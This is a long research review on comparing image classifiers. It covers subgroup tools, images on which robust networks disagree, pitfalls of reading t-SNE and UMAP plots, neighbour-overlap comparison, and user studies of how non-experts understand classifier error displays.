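When a tool makes it easy to select subsets, users are more likely to find differences that are due to chance. Suppose a user compares two equally good classifiers on 20 separate subgroups and counts any p below 0.05 as a finding. The chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 here, but this makes real differences harder to detect.

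CBoxer has two features meant to discourage such over-generalising. One splits the test items at random and can hide one part, so the user can explore the visible part and then check any finding on the hidden one. The other, the bootstrap, creates new test sets by drawing items at random from the original, allowing repeats. Gleicher and colleagues applied it to classifiers that used word counts to predict whether a text dated from after 1642. Random forests did best when each classifier used its best threshold, and they also beat logistic regression in all ten bootstrap test sets.

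The ten test sets are weaker evidence than they seem because they all reuse the same documents. The bootstrap shows how much a result depends on which of these documents happen to count more, but it can't correct for the user having searched for a striking result. If the user picks a subset of ten items because A beats B 9 to 5 on it, the bootstrap versions will also show a gap of about four on average. A hidden part of the data is a better check, as long as the user looks at it only once or twice.

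Users can ignore both features, and Gleicher and colleagues acknowledge that sampling tools can't prevent misuse. They planned to add statistical tests. They also write that people outside their team had made limited use of CBoxer, so it is still unknown whether the features reduce false conclusions.

CBoxer is also limited to yes/no questions, so a classifier with 100 classes must first be reduced to something like "flower or not". And because it rejects items by their scores, it would probably have kept many of Kalita and Singh's attacked images, which tended to receive higher confidence than clean ones.

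### Images on which robust networks disagree

Two accurate classifiers give the same answer to most test images, so those images don't help anyone choose between them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which two networks disagree, then asked people which network was right.

They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. With changes of up to 4 out of 255 in each colour value, their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each image, the researchers gave two of the networks different target classes, such as lion for f and race car for g, and searched for an image x that minimised

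−ln f(lion | x) − ln g(race car | x).

If f gives lion a probability of 0.9 and g gives race car a probability of 0.8, the sum is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. The sum approaches 0 only when both probabilities approach 1.

Reznik and colleagues searched for images using BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of random numbers and a mixture of classes, rather than by changing pixels directly, which in earlier work with two robust networks had often produced images that people could not recognise. An evolutionary algorithm tested 22 lists at a time and drew the next 22 from around the most successful ones. The algorithm uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it.

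With eight classes, there are 56 ways to assign two different targets to a pair of networks. The researchers ran at least eight searches for each combination and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement, for a total of 1,008 images across the six pairs of networks. Sixty participants each judged 168 images, so that ten people judged each image. For each one, they chose between the two target classes and stated whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

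| Prediction of a participant's choice | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Four networks, on images made to split them from another network | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Four networks, on images made to split two other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on all the images | 60.7–73.2% |

The figures in the first row are what guessing between two classes would give, but this is partly a result of the design. The two networks being compared always give opposite answers, so each participant's choice agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be 50%. The design did not require all four to be so close to that average, however. In a simulation where one network's preferences matched those of the participants, that network predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices. None of the real networks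 came near this, so none of them matched how people see the images.

The four networks matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even on images where all ten people agreed, so unclear images don't explain the result. When participants said they were certain, the networks matched their choices 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority choice among the other participants matched theirs at least 92.6% of the time. On a measure that gave more weight to confident answers, the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, corresponded weakly with people.

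The forced average does not affect the last two rows of the table. In those rows, robust networks agree with people more often when the images target other networks, but still less often than people agree with one another. Much of each network's disagreement with people is therefore specific to that network, and testing it only on images made against other networks would not reveal it.

A robust and confident network can therefore place the boundary between classes where no person would. Robustness to small perturbations doesn't rule this out, because the generated images don't have to be close to any photograph. Among the 17 further networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between robust accuracy and agreement with people. With so few networks, though, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant, so they may have missed a moderate one.

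The study also can't show that adversarial training makes networks less like people, because it included no standard networks. In the earlier work with images made by changing pixels, when a robust network was paired with a standard one, people tended to agree with the robust one.

The networks may also be less confident than their reported probabilities suggest. For the images that Reznik and colleagues display, the networks give their target classes an average probability of 0.99, but the researchers calculate this after leaving out the other 998 classes. A network that gives lion 0.30 and race car 0.003 also reaches 0.99 by this calculation, though its confidence in any class is at most 0.70.

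Deliberately selected images can't show how often two networks disagree on ordinary photographs, or which network is more accurate on them. The researchers searched for disagreement and kept the strongest cases, so they could have collected the same 1,008 images whether the networks confidently disagree on one photograph in ten or one in a million. Estimating that rate requires a random sample of photographs from the intended use and a count of the four cells in the table for A and B.

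## How t-SNE and UMAP plots are misread, and what to compare instead

Comparing predictions item by item doesn't show how each network represents its inputs, so researchers often project the embeddings with t-SNE or UMAP, as AdvEx does for its paired plots, and compare the clusters. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) examined in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* whether researchers use such plots for purposes the two methods can serve. They studied visual analytics, a field that builds interactive tools for exploring data, so one would expect its researchers to understand projections well.

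### A review of 136 papers

Jeon and colleagues searched the major visualisation journals and conferences for papers published since 2008, the year t-SNE appeared. They found 312 and kept the 136 that used an existing projection method to display high-dimensional data. They sorted the uses of the plots into seven tasks. Three are identification tasks: finding outliers, clusters or a point's neighbours. Four are measurement tasks: judging the distances between points, the distances between clusters, the density of clusters, or the separation between labelled classes.

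They defined misuse as applying a method to a task that depends on structure the method isn't designed to preserve. Based on earlier benchmarks and user studies, they judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for identification. For measurement, they recommended PCA or multidimensional scaling (MDS), which is designed to preserve all the distances between points. The separation between classes matters most when comparing classifiers. t-SNE can show whether two classes mix, but it tends to exaggerate the distance between them.

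t-SNE appeared in 75 of the 136 papers and UMAP in 31. Most papers chose a suitable method for identification, but far fewer did so for measurement. t-SNE accounted for the most misuses, and UMAP had the highest ratio of misuse to use. About half the uses of PCA and MDS were also misuses, so the problem goes beyond two popular methods. Some 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Others defended t-SNE or UMAP as faithful to the data while using it for an unsuitable task.

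Jeon and colleagues counted mismatches between method and task, but a paper with a mismatch may still have reached the right conclusion. Nearly all the studies they examined left out their settings, so they rated each method as a whole, even though settings can change how well a method suits a task. The frequencies they found may not hold in other fields. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business used simple methods like PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. Like Jeon and colleagues, they found uses that could lead to spurious interpretations.

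### Why the misuse continues

Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use projections in their work and concluded that the main cause of misuse is limited knowledge. Four of the 12 knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four could hardly tell the three apart. Four had adjusted settings without understanding their effects. Five said fellow researchers recommend t-SNE and UMAP, and two said they follow such advice from their advisers or seniors without question. Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested the same three methods.

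Some answers suggest that incentives also matter. Three participants used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would question a less familiar method. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated classes or clusters. A researcher who understood t-SNE perfectly would face the same temptations. Jeon and colleagues do mention a lack of motivation, and report that misuse continued after widely read guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared in 2016 and 2019.

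Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight experts on projection methods. Five blamed the misuse on polished software libraries that make t-SNE and UMAP much easier to run than the alternatives, and two suggested that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters. All eight agreed that misuse persists, but this is weak confirmation because they were recruited from researchers who had written papers about the problem.

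Tuning for separation is particularly harmful when comparing two classifiers. If a researcher tries ten plot settings for a new network and only one for the old one, the new network's classes will probably look better separated even if the two networks are equally good.

### Gaps and cluster sizes

t-SNE first converts the distances from each point i to the other points into probabilities of being its neighbour:

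p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the original distance between points i and j, and the sum covers every point except i. The value σ_i controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. t-SNE sets it separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity.

This formula explains why the gap between two clusters on the page is a poor measure of the distance between them in the data. With σ_i = 1, the numerator is 0.61 for a point at distance 1, about 0.000004 at distance 5 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at distance 10. The last two are both practically zero, so a gap of 10 may look no wider on the page than a gap of 5. UMAP has the same weakness because it links each point only to its nearest neighbours. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists who study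 individual cells, says that the distances between cell types on a UMAP plot are meaningless.

If one network's embeddings place cats and dogs 5 units apart and another's place them 10 units apart, with the same spread within each class, the two t-SNE plots could show equal gaps, or even a wider gap for the first network. To compare the distances, a researcher should calculate them from the original embeddings and divide each by a typical distance within the same network, as with the movement of attacked images in AdvEx.

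The size of a cluster is unreliable because σ_i adapts to the crowding around each point. If all the distances within a cluster far from the others shrink to a tenth, t-SNE reduces σ_i to a tenth as well, and the probabilities within the cluster stay the same. A tighter group of frogs in one network's plot therefore doesn't show that this network represents frogs more consistently than the other. Jeon and colleagues point to densMAP, a variant of UMAP that preserves density better, but the average distance between frogs in the original embeddings measures this consistency more directly.

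### Clusters that t-SNE exaggerates

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that even a perfectly clustered plot doesn't reveal how strongly the original data cluster. Their proof relies on an unusual property of t-SNE: adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the set of possible layouts unchanged. The reason is that

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²).

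The first factor is the same in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

They measured the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. A point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Scores near 1 mean the clusters are compact and far apart, and scores near 0 mean they are barely separated.

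Suppose a network's embeddings form two clusters, with all distances equal to 1 within a cluster and 3 between clusters. The silhouette score is (3 − 1) / 3, or 0.67. If a second network's squared distances are all larger by 100, they are 101 and 109 instead of 1 and 9. Its distances are therefore 10.05 and 10.44, and its score is only 0.04. t-SNE can draw the same plot for both networks, although the first separates the clusters far more relative to their spread.

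Bergam and colleagues also used measurements of 2,638 single cells to build an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters. Its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The two UMAP plots placed the clusters differently but were otherwise similar.

This insensitivity can also be useful. Random noise spread thinly over thousands of coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE may filter it out and reveal real groups. Earlier proofs cited by Bergam and colleagues show that t-SNE separates groups that are far enough apart in the original data. Clusters in a plot may therefore be real, but how clearly they separate doesn't show how distinct the groups are in the original data.

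In extreme cases, the clusters may not be real. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the distances very slightly. Depending on the changes, t-SNE drew very different pictures, any of which could be mistaken for a discovery. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical analysis of UMAP, advises researchers to confirm anything they find in a UMAP plot by experiment.

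### One setting, one seed, one extra point

Both methods also use random numbers, so a second run on the same embeddings can move the clusters. If two plots of one network differ as much as the plots of two different networks, the difference is not evidence that the networks differ. Plotting each network several times shows how much its plots vary between runs.

Repeating a t-SNE run at the same perplexity won't expose artefacts caused by that perplexity. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, drew 500 points from two overlapping groups and plotted them with t-SNE. The plot broke into many small pieces at a perplexity of 5. At 50, the pieces disappeared, but the groups looked more separate than they were. If one network's frog images split into five clusters only at a low perplexity, the clusters probably don't represent five kinds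 of frog.

Liu and colleagues choose the perplexity using a singularity score, which measures how sensitive a dot's position is to a tiny change in the original point. As the perplexity rises, the highest scores fall steeply and then level off, and Liu and colleagues recommend a value at or slightly above this turning point. Two networks may have different turning points, so a researcher could plot both networks at both values and trust only the differences that appear at each value.

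The choice of data can matter as much as the settings. Bergam and colleagues plotted 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups. They then added one point at the average position of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, almost every point is closer to the centre than to any other point. With a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, two points from the same group are typically about 63 units apart, while each is about 45 from the group's centre. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and t-SNE assigned it much of the probability that had gone to neighbours within each group. A PCA plot of the same data barely changed.

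If a plot combines clean and attacked images, and the attack moves one network's embeddings close to their average, t-SNE may also rearrange the dots for the clean images, even though the clean images' embeddings haven't changed. Plotting the clean images alone would show whether this had happened.

### Cleaner clusters, but not more certainty or robustness

Liu and colleagues give an example of a t-SNE plot that makes a classifier look more certain than it is. They plotted the embeddings of test images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For some ambiguous images, the network spread its probability over several classes, but t-SNE placed many of these images in well-separated clusters, where they looked like clear cases. Liu and colleagues call this effect "overconfidence-inducing", though they didn't test whether the plot misled readers.

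They explain the effect by gradually moving one extra point from the centre of one group to the centre of another. They keep all the other dots fixed and place the new dot where the t-SNE loss is lowest. Near the halfway point, there are two good positions, one in each cluster, with higher loss between them. The best position is in one cluster when the point has moved 47% of the way, and in the other at 48%. A tiny change in the embedding can therefore move a dot across a wide gap, and an image halfway between two classes may have no good position outside the two clusters.

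Suppose two networks are equally accurate, but one is unsure about 500 test images and the other about only 50. A t-SNE plot may show ten clean clusters for each network and hide most of this difference. Temperature scaling acts after the embedding, so it can also change a network's confidence without moving any dots. Colouring the dots by calibrated confidence would show how sure each network is about each image.

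The less robust network can also have the cleaner clusters. Suppose each input has two coordinates and belongs to one of two classes. Network E uses only the first coordinate, and network F uses only the second, which it multiplies by 100 to get its embedding.

| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between class centres in the input | 2 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation within each class in the input | 0.5 | 0.01 |
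| Distance between class centres in the embedding | 2 | 20 |
| That distance divided by the standard deviation | 4 | 20 |
| Distance from a class centre to the boundary in the input | 1 | 0.1 |

F's clusters are much cleaner, even allowing for the different scales. But if the boundary lies midway between the classes, an attacker can move a typical input across it with a change only a tenth as large as the other classifier requires. A real example is AdvEx's standard ResNet-34, which had clean clusters but whose accuracy fell sharply under attack.

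A plot may also hide inputs that belong to none of the classes. Liu and colleagues ran their ResNet-18 on photographs of textures, which it had not been trained to recognise, and t-SNE put some of them inside the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, Bergam and colleagues found that PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. They also proved that no finished t-SNE layout can place a single point extremely far from all the others, however far away it was in the original data.

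These results conflict with Jeon and colleagues' judgement that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding outliers. They based that judgement largely on a user study in which people identified outliers better with these methods than with PCA. Both findings could be true if t-SNE shows some moderately unusual points clearly but absorbs others into clusters. For a classifier that may receive unfamiliar images, the absorbed points are the most dangerous to miss. Jeon and colleagues may therefore have counted some risky uses of t-SNE as correct in their review.

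### Warnings in the plot

Liu and colleagues' perturbation score identifies dots that might easily have landed elsewhere. To compute it, they shift one original point by a moderate amount in several directions, keep the other dots fixed, and measure how far that point's dot moves. In three clusters that contained misplaced textures, the score distinguished textures from CIFAR-10 images with an average AUROC of 0.75, a modest improvement over the 0.70 reached by kernel PCA, an older method.

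Within those clusters, the score correlated with the entropy of the network's probabilities at 0.49 to 0.64. Anyone who can run the classifier can calculate that entropy, so the score is most useful when a dataset comes without class probabilities. The score is also slow to compute. The exact version took 35 seconds per point on a laptop, and an approximation that skips unlikely points took 0.47 seconds on average. At that speed, 10,000 images would take about 78 minutes per network.

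*LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) adds several warnings of distortion to the plot itself. The tool shows how the language model BERT represents a word at each layer, with one scatterplot per layer. It finds clusters in the original embeddings and outlines them on the plot, so an outline that stretches across several visible clusters is a sign of distortion. It can also draw a line from each dot to its nearest neighbours in the original space. A long line means the projection has separated two close neighbours. Matrices beside the plots show the original distances between all pairs of points.

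LayerFlow can also colour each dot by a distortion score. Suppose a word has 10 other members in its original cluster and 90 words outside it. If only 6 of the 10 closest dots on the plot are members, 4 members are missing, so the false negative rate is 40%. The other 4 dots are words from outside the cluster. Dividing them by all 90 outside words gives a false positive rate of 4.4%, although a reader might reasonably expect 4 out of 10. The experts who tried LayerFlow found such scores among the hardest parts to interpret and asked for a better explanation of how the tool calculates them.

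The scores depend on how well the tool finds clusters in the original space. In one case study, a computational linguist examining the word "cell" saw poor scores where UMAP had placed biological cells, prison cells and political cells close together but still separate. The linguist traced the poor scores to the clustering step. For the word "post", similar warnings were justified, but establishing this took several views. The evaluation involved only this linguist and three visualisation experts, and the examples had at most about 150 points per layer.

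One of LayerFlow's display options moves clusters up or down so that the lines between layers don't overlap, which further distorts the distances between clusters.

Warnings of this kind would help a reader decide which parts of each classifier's plot to ignore, but they don't rank the classifiers. A distortion score measures how faithfully a plot represents the embeddings behind it, so the network with the better score may still be less certain or less robust.

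### Comparing neighbours instead of positions

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by comparing each item's neighbours in the original embeddings. Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan built a tool around this idea after interviewing 13 people who work with embeddings (*Embedding Comparator*, 2022). Several distrusted t-SNE, and one had stopped using it because, with enough time, "you can tease apart whatever you want".

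For each item, the tool finds the k nearest neighbours in both models and calculates their overlap, known as the Jaccard similarity:

overlap = number of neighbours in both lists / number of different neighbours in the two lists together

Suppose k is 10 and the two models share 7 of an image's neighbours. Each model also has 3 neighbours that the other lacks, so there are 7 + 3 + 3 = 13 different neighbours, and the overlap is 7/13, or 0.54. An overlap of 0.54 means that the models share 70% of each model's neighbours. The overlap would be the same if they shared 35 neighbours at the tool's default of k = 50.

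The calculation uses no projection or random numbers, and the two embeddings can differ in scale and number of dimensions. The tool still draws scatterplots for context, using PCA by default, but its main display puts the items with the lowest and highest overlap side by side. In one example, Boggust and colleagues compared word embeddings before and after training on film reviews. The neighbours of "bore" changed from words like "carrying" to words like "boring", which a reader could easily miss among thousands of moving dots.

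In one study, 15 participants reported their first insight after an average of 1 minute 16 seconds with the tool, compared with 8 minutes 13 seconds in a programming notebook. They averaged 10.7 insights with the tool and 4.1 with the notebook. Boggust and colleagues counted an insight whenever a participant described a meaningful similarity or difference, and they don't report checking whether it was correct. The participants compared words, so the study doesn't show how well the approach works for image classifiers.

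Two classifiers can agree in their predictions and still have a low overlap. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of frogs. Suppose two networks both separate the frogs perfectly from everything else but arrange them in unrelated ways. With k = 10, they would share about 0.1 neighbours per frog on average, so the overlap would be close to 0 even though both classify every frog correctly. A useful baseline is the overlap between two training runs of the same architecture.

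A high overlap can also hide differences. Adding 100 to every squared distance, as in the earlier example, keeps the distances in the same order, so every item keeps the same neighbours. The overlap is a perfect 1, but the silhouette score falls from 0.67 to 0.04. Comparing neighbours shows which items a network treats as similar, but you need the original distances to compare how strong the clusters are.

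Neighbour overlap could also help compare robustness if a researcher found an image's nearest clean images before and after an attack, within each network, and calculated the overlap between the two lists. Unlike the distance an attacked image moves, this overlap wouldn't depend on the scale of the embeddings. But an attack can change an image's neighbours without changing its predicted class, or change the class while leaving most of the neighbours the same, so the researcher would still need to count how many predictions changed.

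## What non-experts understood when tested

The researchers who misread t-SNE plots knew what the dots stood for, but a doctor or manager who has to choose between two classifiers may never have seen such a plot. To find out what these readers understand, a study has to include questions with right answers, because people can like a chart and still misread it.

### Three displays of the same errors

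*Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors* (Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman, 2018) tested three displays of a classifier's mistakes with 18 people. Six worked in machine learning, six in mathematics but not machine learning, and six outside machine learning, mathematics and computer science. Each person used only one display, with two people from each group per display.

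Suppose 100 of 1,000 tissue samples are cancerous. A classifier flags 80 of these and misses 20, and it also flags 90 of the 900 healthy samples. If cancer is the "positive" class, the 20 missed samples are false negatives and the 90 false alarms are false positives. The three displays present these results differently:

- The table lists the four counts: 80, 20, 90 and 810. With more than two classes, it becomes a confusion matrix.
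- The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of cancerous samples flagged, here 80%, against the share of healthy samples flagged, here 10%. Each possible threshold for flagging a sample gives one point.
- The bar chart, which the research team designed and called Classee, has one bar for the cancerous samples and one for the healthy samples. Flagged samples are above a zero line and the rest are below it, so the first bar has 80 samples above the line and 20 below. Colours also separate the four groups.

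The participants solved 15 tasks using artificial data and rated their confidence in each answer. Six tasks were about a yes/no classifier with five possible thresholds. For example, participants had to find the threshold with the most false positives and choose a suitable one for detecting cancer cells. The other nine tasks involved five classes. In the last three, participants had to decide which of two classifiers would make fewer errors, either for one class or for all five.

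On the yes/no tasks, people trained in machine learning or mathematics gave almost no wrong answers with any display, while non-experts gave more. Non-experts were overconfident with the table. Their confidence was lower with the bar chart and the ROC curve, and better reflected their mistakes.

With five classes, most participants did well on the first three tasks but not on the fourth, which asked whether the classifier was likely to mistake class A for class E, class E for class A, or both. On later tasks, wrong answers were rare with the bar chart but still common with the other two displays. However, Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues write in their technical report that non-experts gave about as many wrong answers with the bar chart as with the ROC display, and were much less confident. So the bar chart's advantage over the ROC display on these tasks probably came mostly from trained participants.

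The comparison also favoured the bar chart in some ways. The ROC display lacked information needed for one task, so nobody could have worked out the answer from it. The researchers acknowledge that the table's colours were poorly scaled, which made differences within a column hard to see.

The experiment is too small to rank the displays for non-experts. Two non-experts used each display, and each answered three questions about choosing a classifier. Someone guessing between two classifiers would get at least five of the six answers right 11% of the time. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues present the study as mainly qualitative, and its best evidence is what participants said while they worked.

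### False positives, false negatives and the wrong denominator

Twelve of the 18 participants, including some who worked in machine learning, had trouble with the terms. "Positive" refers to the classifier's answer, but many took it to mean the true class. One participant found it odd to call cancer the positive class. Another concluded that false negatives were not errors, because "false" and "negative" seemed to belong together.

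Ten participants had trouble with the direction of errors. Suppose a classifier labels 10 items from class A as E, and 40 items from class E as A. Class A has then lost 10 items and gained 40, so a count of items labelled A is 30 too high. A reader has to look along both a row and a column of a confusion matrix to see this. Some participants, including two machine learning practitioners, looked at only one. All but one of the people using the matrix also mixed up false negatives and false positives.

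People misunderstood which group the ROC curve's percentages referred to. In the cancer example, the classifier flags 80% of the cancerous samples, but only 47% of the flagged samples (80 of 170) are cancerous. A reader could easily mistake the first figure for the second. The curve doesn't show class sizes, so a reader can't work out the second figure from it.

Participants' opinions of the displays were a poor guide to how well they understood them. One person who hated graphs gave the bar chart the lowest possible rating on almost every question, but answered all the yes/no tasks correctly and with high confidence. With five classes, the ROC display got the most positive feedback from all three groups, even though wrong answers were common. Its few dots on a grid may have made the problem look simpler than it was.

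### When people follow a wrong answer

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, tested 33 staff at a US national laboratory, 17 of whom had no background in machine learning or data analysis. A classifier suggested the species of a leaf, and each participant decided whether to follow the suggestion.

The display also showed related leaves from the training data, chosen to include examples of other species near the decision boundary. It arranged them in a grid with one column for each species, a tree leading from the new leaf to leaves of other species, or a graph linking similar leaves. Each leaf appeared either as a greyscale photograph or as a rose chart, a circular diagram of the measurements the classifier used. Participants in a control condition saw no related leaves.

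Each participant made 27 decisions in every condition. The classifier was right in 20 of them, so someone who always followed it would be right 74% of the time. Yang and colleagues counted how often participants followed a wrong suggestion (overtrust) and how often they rejected a right one (undertrust). A display that persuaded people to follow every suggestion would remove all undertrust but leave overtrust at its maximum of 7 decisions in 27.

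All the explanations reduced overtrust and improved decisions overall. Photographs also reduced undertrust, but the result for rose charts was unclear. Photographs led to better decisions than rose charts by 1.9 standard deviations, a very large difference. The three layouts (tree, graph and grid) led to similar decisions with photographs. With rose charts, the tree and graph worked better than the grid, although participants rated the grid easiest to understand.

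Photographs probably helped because participants could compare the leaves themselves. A photograph shows details that the classifier's measurements leave out, so participants may have made good decisions by recognising the leaf rather than by understanding the classifier. Participants also learned after every decision whether the classifier had been right, which rarely happens so quickly in practice.

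Participants believed they were using a different classifier in each condition, but the classifier was always the same. The quality of their decisions still changed with the display. So if a company shows one classifier's answers with photographs and another's with charts of measurements, differences in how people use the two classifiers may come from the displays.

Non-experts were somewhat more confident in their decisions than experts. They may also have made slightly better decisions overall and followed slightly more wrong suggestions, but Yang and colleagues treat both differences as inconclusive.

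### Estimating accuracy from a picture

Grossmann, Bernard and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Layout Really Matter?*, asked people to estimate a classifier's accuracy from a scatterplot of 400 images. A coloured border around each image showed which of four classes the classifier had chosen. The 72 participants were online crowd workers, and 31% claimed above-average knowledge of machine learning. Each judged classifiers that were roughly 50%, 75% and 100% accurate on two image collections, one of clothing and one of animals.

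The table gives the average difference between the estimates and the true accuracy.

| Accuracy of the classifier | Clothing | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.9 points too high | 7.6 points too high |
| Medium | 9.8 points too low | 6.0 points too low |
| High | 10.9 points too low | 16.0 points too low |

People could tell the three levels apart, but they underestimated the differences. In their estimates, the gap between the best and worst classifiers was about 15 points too small for clothing and 24 points too small for animals. Some of this is unavoidable, because nobody can overestimate an accuracy of 100%. The effect may also be larger among the general public, because the researchers excluded anyone who estimated an accuracy below 80% for a plot in which every label was right. This attention check removed some of the people most likely to underestimate a good classifier.

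Grossmann and colleagues also varied the layout, from nearly random arrangements to tight clusters of images with the same predicted class. Forcing the predicted classes into separate groups had almost no effect on the estimates. Layouts based on more informative image features seemed to help a little. People underestimated accuracy by 1.6 points on average with these layouts and by 6 to 8 points with layouts based on weaker features, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). With only eight people for each of the nine layouts, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

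Layout may have mattered little because participants zoomed in and checked individual images. Those who spent longer made smaller errors. Checking individual images amounts to taking a sample, and the sample's size limits how precise the estimate can be. If a classifier is right on 75% of the images, checking 40 at random typically gives an estimate within about 7 percentage points of the true accuracy.

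The participants' estimates were more accurate than those from cross-validation, which trains a classifier on some of the labelled images and tests it on the rest. But each classifier had only 20 labelled images, so one image changed the cross-validation result by 5 percentage points. With thousands of labelled test images, a computed accuracy would be far more precise than an estimate made by looking at a plot.

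People can't judge a classifier's robustness by looking at the images it has labelled. They can see when it has labelled a coat as a shoe, but a correctly labelled photograph doesn't show how small a change would make the classifier get it wrong.

In *Visual Cue Effects on a Classification Accuracy Estimation Task in Immersive Scatterplots*, Yang, Tompkin and colleagues tested plots more like the embedding plots in this report. They asked 32 people to estimate a neural network's accuracy from a scatterplot of the outputs of its last hidden layer, on a monitor or in a virtual reality headset. Letting participants move around or rotate the plot generally improved their estimates, while other visual cues such as shading mostly had small effects. All the participants knew at least some machine learning, and training sessions helped them learn how the plots related to accuracy. Clearer clusters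 often go with higher accuracy in a trained network, but someone who also used them to judge robustness could choose the wrong network, as the earlier example of networks E and F shows.

### How designers usually evaluate their tools

In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) reviewed 52 papers on interactive visual tools for machine learning, including Perturber and Boxer. Every paper supported its tool with case studies or imagined examples of use, and about two thirds also collected users' opinions. Only eight measured how well people performed, for example by timing them or scoring their answers.

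Designers mostly consulted machine learning experts. Twenty-six papers involved them when working out what the tool should do, while five involved experts in the field where the classifier would be used. These early studies had between 2 and 20 participants, and in three papers the authors themselves took part. Several teams later asked the same experts to evaluate the finished tool.

The examples were also narrow, since many papers relied on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 or MNIST, whose patterns researchers already know well. A designer can then build a tool to display a familiar pattern and call it a success when that pattern appears. Subramonyam and Hullman point out that one to three successful examples show only that a tool can help. Researchers would need many more cases and a comparison with experts working without the tool to show that it usually helps.

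Despite this, papers often drew general conclusions about the value of human knowledge in machine learning. Only 19 of the 52 reported what happened to a model after someone acted on an insight from the tool. According to the review, Perturber's designers were among the few who tested whether users' observations held for other inputs and another network.

Subramonyam and Hullman accept small exploratory studies but ask authors to limit their claims to what they tested. They also recommend reporting how long people need to learn a tool and where they get confused. Their review focused on tools for changing or improving models and left out papers about trust and fairness in later use, so its figures don't describe all research on lay readers.

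### The comparison that participants never had to make

None of these experiments tested whether people without technical training can judge from projections which of two classifiers is more robust. Participants in Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues' experiment chose between two classifiers, but by the number of errors on unperturbed data. The other experiments didn't involve choosing between classifiers. The AdvEx study with novices tested knowledge of attacks but had no scored comparison of two networks.

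Non-experts may plausibly think that a bright area on a confidence map is safe, that a dot in the middle of a cluster is a robust prediction, or that neat clusters mean a network resists attacks. Each of these conclusions would be wrong, for the reasons given in earlier sections. But these experiments can't show how often non-experts draw them, so claims that they do are extrapolations.

The three experiments that included non-experts also left out the classifier's own confidence. Participants in all three rated their own confidence or comfort with their answers, not the classifier's confidence. The results therefore can't show whether lay readers understand that a classifier should be right nine times out of ten when it is "90% confident", or whether they would also take this to mean that the classifier is hard to fool.

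In a simple, direct test, researchers could choose pairs of networks whose robust accuracy they had already measured with a strong attack, and ask each participant which network was harder to fool. In some pairs, the less robust network should have the cleaner clusters or the higher confidence, so that participants who rely on those cues choose wrongly. If each person judged one pair and 65% chose correctly, about 85 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from guessing. One group could use only the projections and another only a short written summary.

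### Words and counts to put beside the picture

Such a summary might read as follows, with invented numbers:

Classifiers A and B labelled the same 1,000 photographs. A was right on 910 and B on 890. A was at least 90% sure of 800 answers, and 760 of those were right. B was at least 90% sure of 600, and 588 were right. We then searched for tiny changes to each photograph that would fool each classifier. A was still right on 300 photographs and B on 450, though a better search might lower either number.

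This shows that A's answers are more often certain, but B is more robust. The counts also show what each figure is a share of, which participants had trouble working out from ROC curves. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues cite earlier research in which people understood probability problems better when the denominator was named.

Little of this advice has direct support from the experiments. The table shows what they tested with non-experts.

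| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Give counts and the size of each class | Tested only as one feature of a display, with two non-experts for each display |
| Separate true and predicted classes by position and colour | Tested only as part of the bar chart, with two non-experts |
| Name both classes in the label, such as "cancer, classified as healthy" | Suggested after the bar chart experiment, but not tested |
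| Show related photographs next to an answer | Tested with 17 non-experts deciding whether to follow a suggestion, and it helped |
| Print the accuracy | Not compared with a picture alone, but average estimates from pictures were 4 to 16 points off |
| Give the number of correct answers at a stated confidence | Not tested |
| Give the number of correct answers under the same kind of attack | Not tested |
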